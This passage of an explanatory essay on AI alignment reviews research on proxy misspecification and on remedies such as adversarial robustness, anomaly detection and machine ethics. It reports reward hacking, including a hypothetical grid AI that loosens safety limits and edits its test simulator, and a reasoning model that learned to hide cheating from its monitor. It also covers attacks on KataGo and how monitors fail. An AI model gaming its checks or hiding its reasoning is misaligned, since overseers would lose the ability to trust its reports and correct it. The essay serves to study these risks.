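- *Actual Balance*: some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

Actual Balance is plausible for many things people care about, but "worse than today" could mean anything from a drab world, if the ignored feature is beauty, to the death of everyone, if it is breathable air. Neth's results also cover only the long run, not how fast the decline comes, and they assume an optimizer with enough control to change every feature. He notes that a lack of control might prevent the failure, though he would not count on it.

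*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what a safety test could miss if developers release an AI after checking that its values nearly match human values. The paper calls a set of values catastrophic if, as the AI's optimizing power grows without limit, the expected outcome approaches the worst one available by human standards, regardless of the starting point and method of optimization.

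Their simplest theorem covers a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect. A catastrophic proxy can pass the test as soon as the test tolerates an error about a single state. Cross and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that controls two railroad switches:

| State of the junction | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
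| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three states out of four, but a strong optimizer will still crash the trains. With a million states, it could be right about all but one and still cause a catastrophe. If people do regard some states as perfect, the AI generally has to be wrong about all of those and one more for this to happen. In a continuous world, where each state blends gradually into its neighbors, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for any test that allows some error, however strict. They build one by adding a very thin spike of high value at the worst point.

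The argument also covers misweighing, in which the AI values everything people value but trades the items off at different rates. Such an AI wastes nothing, so it ends up on the frontier where one good can increase only if another decreases. But it could end up at any point on that frontier, including the one people like least. In one example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. How bad the outcome can get depends on the shape of the frontier, and the very worst outcome requires a fairly unusual shape.

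All of these theorems show that a bad proxy exists, but Cross and colleagues are clear that they do not show how likely training is to produce it. They describe the spike as not particularly natural and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. Similarly, for any exam with a pass mark below 100%, a student could pass while getting only the question about a lethal dose wrong. This possibility is a reason not to treat the exam as proof of safety, but a hospital cannot infer from it how many such students there are.

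Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to a claim about typical objectives. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions leading to them. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between what a highly capable agent achieves by maximizing a random goal and the better outcome an agent achieves by acting in complete ignorance. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random goal rearranges the world, while an untrained robot falls over.

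Their main theorem gives the least information an objective must contain to stay above the threshold:

Information needed ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

The information is the number of bits the objective conveys about the designer's real preferences. *p* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. When *p* is small, the objective has to cover a long list of fallback outcomes. *D* measures how far the safety threshold is above the value of pursuing a random goal, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

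The force of the argument depends on how large these quantities are. If the threshold is 0.5, a random goal yields roughly 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the theorem requires about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many phone photos. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for a coding agent. They suppose that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, though nobody has measured either number.

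The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But someone who knows that a blackout on Tuesday would be bad can guess that one on Wednesday would be too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes with equal value, and argue that clustering would not help much. However, they treat a whole cluster as no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. That seems wrong for many important clusters, since an agent can more easily bring about a year without blackouts than one exact sequence of events.

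Their own example is more persuasive than the estimate. An AI maintains the software for an electrical grid, and its objective rewards fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designers could patch this loophole, but they would have to anticipate it and every other loophole.

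Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a weak enough optimizer of some flawed objective does better than the ignorant baseline. Their theorems about catastrophe therefore apply only to highly capable agents, and only to objectives that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. The theorems do not cover most present-day systems, which developers train for a limited time and then release without further learning. Such a system is not explicitly maximizing anything once it is in use, but it may still behave as though it were, as the later version of o3 did when it broke its promise.

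## The proposed remedies and their weaknesses

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend four kinds of research against proxy misspecification. Adversarial robustness should make a proxy harder to exploit, and anomaly detection should reveal when a system is gaming it. Moral decision-making and value clarification should make proxies represent human values better. Only the last two address the flaw in the objective. In the terms of the risk equation, robustness reduces vulnerability and anomaly detection reduces exposure, but neither reduces the hazard.

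They give each area one to three dots for importance (how much risk would fall if the research made substantial progress), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring).

| Remedy | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
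| Value clarification | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the product of the three factors should influence which problem a researcher picks. Multiplying the dots puts moral decision-making first with 18, followed by anomaly detection with 12, value clarification with 9 and robustness with 6. (Nobody should lean on this arithmetic. They call the ratings rough estimates, and the ratings date from 2022.)

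### Hardening the proxy

The robustness proposal involves two AI systems:

1. Developers train one AI to score outcomes or actions by human values. This is the human value proxy.
2. They give a second AI the task of earning high scores from the first.
3. The second AI searches for high-scoring behavior. Some of what it finds is good, and some of it only exploits the first AI's mistakes.
4. Developers harden the first AI until its mistakes are rare and hard to find.
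5. Gaming the score is now harder than doing what the developers meant, so the second AI does what they meant.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think that making bad behavior harder is more realistic than looking for a perfect defense. That seems right for an optimizer with limited resources, but one that seeks the highest possible score will use a difficult exploit if it scores better than any honest plan. Hardening the proxy against such an optimizer means removing those exploits or making them impossible to carry out.

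They go further and write that a fully robust human value function "should be safe to optimize". Suppose a care home puts an AI in charge and judges it by what families say after their Sunday visits. The target is what the families say, and the proxy is a model that predicts it.

| Plan | Residents' wellbeing | Families' verdict | Proxy before hardening | Proxy after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
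| Good care all week | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Good care on Sundays only | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Neglect, plus reports full of phrases the proxy overrates | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Hardening the proxy improves the AI's behavior, since it now looks after the residents on Sundays instead of neglecting them all week and writing the reports. The proxy also gives every plan the same rating the families would, so tricks no longer work on it. But the residents are still miserable six days a week, because the care home chose the wrong target.

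Whether the claim about safety holds therefore depends on what "human value function" means. If it means a function that gets human values right in every situation, the claim is nearly true by definition, but building one would take more than robustness. If it means a model that reliably predicts whatever target the developers chose, the care home is a counterexample. Hendrycks and Mazeika presumably meant the first, since they also recommend research on ethics.

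### An attacker who sees everything

One of the sample x-risk sheets shows how they connect this proposal to existing research. A sheet has 15 questions, some with written answers and some with boxes to tick, and one of them asks how the work could hasten existential risk or advance AI capabilities in general. The sample covers a 2018 paper on adversarial training for image classifiers. Developers choose the model's weights to minimize:

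Average over training images of (the largest error that any change of size ε or less can cause)

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue in the sheet that an advanced AI optimizing a proxy resembles a "white-box" attacker, who can inspect the whole model. Such an attacker would find behaviors that exploit every design flaw in the proxy, so the relevant defenses are those that work against white-box attacks.

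They acknowledge that adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images and considerably more expensive to train, and they say that most real-world image classifiers do without it for such reasons. They also concede that the usual ways of measuring the size of a change may be irrelevant to proxies, and that the method would need a suitable measure. Altering a few pixels in an image is a small change that shouldn't turn a cat into a dog. It is much less clear what counts as a small change to a plan for running a care home, and nothing limits an optimizer to small changes anyway.

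Woodside and Hendrycks list similar criticisms in their forum post. Most robustness research studies particular image distortions and ignores unforeseen attacks, and little of what researchers learn about images seems to carry over to text. They also record the objection that two intelligent agents able to reason about each other will necessarily collude, which would make it pointless to harden one against the other. "Necessarily" is too strong, since two systems with different goals may be unable to reach a deal. But the proposal does assume that the scorer won't collude with the system it scores.

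### How far hardening has got

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, takes a pessimistic view of robustness. FAR.AI's researchers attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. They picked Go because they expected programs trained to withstand an opponent to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program 97% of the time. A later adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

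Defenses for image classifiers were also weak. One of the best in 2022 scored 84% on ordinary images, a level that undefended models had reached four years earlier. It could guarantee a correct answer on only 54.6% of images against changes too small for people to see. In 2023, the FAR.AI researchers, who had recently broken a superhuman system, guessed that there was a 20% chance that anyone would solve robustness before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never happen.

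A reasonable reply is that a proxy only has to be right about the things the optimizer actually tries, not every possible attack. Developers can keep collecting human ratings of those things and retraining the proxy. This works as long as people can tell good behavior from bad and rate it quickly enough. FAR.AI's researchers worry about both conditions, since an AI may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool people. In one case, training taught a robot hand to look as if it was grasping an object when it was not.

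Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a learned proxy fails in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" model in place of people and trained smaller proxies on its judgments. They then optimized against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. One way of optimizing was to generate many answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. For this method, the improvement in the gold score followed a simple curve:

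Improvement = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the optimization has moved the answers from where they started, α is how quickly the true score rises at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain as *d* grows. The improvement peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at *d* = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, it peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and is zero when *d* = 10. With a better proxy, for which β = 0.05, it peaks at 5 when *d* = 10 and is zero when *d* = 20.

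On this curve, a better proxy allows more optimization but doesn't make unlimited optimization safe. That supports the common precaution of penalizing a language model for moving too far from its starting point. The experiment also has the limitation that the care home illustrates. Because the gold model was the target, Gao and his co-authors could measure errors about the target but not whether it was a good one.

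### Whether an AI should aim at a score

Some alignment researchers object to the two-AI design itself. They argue that even if it works as planned, the second AI aims for high scores, not for what the scores are meant to measure. It will look for ways to fool the scorer however simple the goal is, so the developers have built one part of the system to attack another. An AI that cared about the residents would have no such motive. It might be wrong about what is good for them, but it wouldn't look for plans that would mislead it.

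This objection applies to an AI that aims at a score after training, but not to using scores during training, which might instill the right goal. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the later version of o3 that sided with its grader is a bad sign.

Other researchers reply that the alternative has a similar problem. Developers have to instill concern for residents, and they could easily instill something slightly different. If they reward the AI when residents are calm, it may come to value calm itself and sedate everyone to achieve it. A powerful AI pursuing calm is no safer for residents than one pursuing a high score, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The dispute is partly about which error is likely to be larger, and neither side has measured that.

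FAR.AI prefers to tolerate fragile proxies instead of perfecting them. The danger depends on how developers use the model that checks an AI system. When the checking model supplies the training reward, exploiting that model directly increases the system's reward, and FAR.AI rates the risk as high. When developers only train a system to imitate examples, the risk is low to medium, but the system's abilities are limited to around human level. Using a checking model only to inspect the finished system is also fairly safe, provided the developers don't keep adjusting the system until it passes. They probably will, since they would be reluctant to discard an expensive model because it failed one test.

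### Watching for gaming

An anomaly detector flags unfamiliar behavior so that a person can review it or the system can switch to a cautious fallback. The traffic agent that stopped its car on the ramp is a good candidate for detection, since smaller agents had merged onto the highway. Pan and colleagues tried this by comparing suspect agents with a trusted one. Different detectors did best in different simulations, so a developer would not have known in advance which to use.

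According to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, detectors for large-scale images in 2021 could not reliably recognize random noise as unusual, even though nothing was trying to fool them. False alarms are also a problem, because operators who get too many stop paying attention. Suppose an AI takes a million actions and games its proxy in 100 of them. A detector that catches 99% of the gaming and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. An operator would have to check about a hundred alarms to find one case of gaming.

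Unusual behavior isn't necessarily bad, since a boat that discovers a faster legitimate route also looks unusual. And gaming that was there from the start doesn't look unusual. A recommender that has always optimized for watch time, for example, does the same thing every day.

Woodside and Hendrycks report the objection that detecting a rogue AI is useless once nobody can stop it. The objection applies more strongly to detecting a takeover than to detecting a bad metric, which a company can usually still change. They also note that detection is a protective measure and doesn't prevent the fault. They doubt that even a superintelligence would catch every new strategy the moment it appeared, which is their reply to the suggestion that smarter models will spot anomalies without special research.

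Language models that reason in writing are easier to monitor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had a weaker model read the reasoning of a stronger one as it learned to code. The stronger model sometimes wrote that it was going to cheat on the tests, and the monitor caught much more cheating by reading the reasoning than by looking at actions alone. The researchers then penalized the model whenever the monitor flagged cheating. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote that it intended to.

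The monitor worked until the researchers made its output part of the reward, and then it became another proxy that could be gamed. Developers can avoid this by keeping the monitor out of training, but then they need another way to fix the problems it catches.

### Teaching better values

Moral decision-making research tries to improve the objective itself. The models Hendrycks and Mazeika envision would detect when a moral principle applies, evaluate the possible actions, choose one and check how it turned out. Their sample sheet on this subject covers *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a 2021 paper they wrote with several colleagues. The paper introduces 25 text adventure games in which an agent explores a world by typing commands. The researchers labeled actions in the games' source code by their morality, so that killing counts as bad and kindness as good. They also built an "artificial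 conscience", which uses a model of what people value to steer the agent away from immoral actions.

In the sheet, they acknowledge that the games offer few opportunities to seek power and may seem irrelevant to existential risk. They answer that agents at the time could not avoid even blatantly terrible actions, and that basic decency is a necessary first step. They also acknowledge that somebody could remove an artificial conscience, and that they had sped up a widely used software library for running language models, which slightly helps capabilities research. (They were assessing their own paper here, and they concluded that this contribution was too minor to tick the box for it.)

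A game's code contains a finite list of things that can happen, so people can label them ahead of time. But an AI running a care home can do things nobody thought to label, and its conscience's judgment of them would be a guess. The labels are also a proxy, since they record what a few researchers thought of each action. Hendrycks and Mazeika correctly say that the method does not depend on human reliability while the agent is operating, but any mistakes in the labels are already in the conscience by then.

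They hope their moral parliament would be harder to game than a single model, because an exploit would have to fool several members at once. FAR.AI's results on Go offer modest support. The strategy that beat KataGo 97% of the time won only about 3% of games against two other programs when the researchers tried it unchanged. But a human member of the team adapted it after a few games and then frequently beat one of those programs. Variety among the judges therefore seems to help most when an opponent can't practice against them.

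Woodside and Hendrycks's post discusses two objections to teaching ethics to machines at all. The first is that ethics may be too unsettled to teach, so perhaps models should learn people's preferences instead. Woodside and Hendrycks worry that preference training just makes models more capable, and they argue that preferences are less reliable than enduring values when circumstances change drastically. The second objection, that people would lose influence over moral decisions, is harder to answer because autonomy is one of the goods the models should protect. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that a model could ask people about doubtful cases, but it would need to know which cases are doubtful.

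Value clarification would help with cases that nobody's current values settle. AI systems would do original moral philosophy and point out inconsistencies in people's views, and developers could then revise an objective as circumstances or arguments changed. In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks wrote only "Nothing" in their entry on what researchers were doing in this area.

One objection in Woodside and Hendrycks's post is that moral philosophy makes no progress, so automating it would be a waste. This seems overstated, given how far opinion has moved on slavery and the treatment of women, though philosophers deserve only part of the credit. Another is that intelligent systems will become good philosophers anyway. Woodside and Hendrycks doubt this because clever and educated people are not especially good at reasoning about vague, abstract subjects.

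They also record the worry that nobody would trust moral progress that came from a machine. Some distrust would be healthy, because people can't check a moral argument line by line as a mathematician checks a proof. They judge it largely by whether it convinces them, even though a convincing argument can be unsound. If developers reward an AI philosopher for arguments that people accept, they will be using acceptance as a proxy for soundness and relying on it to correct their other proxies.
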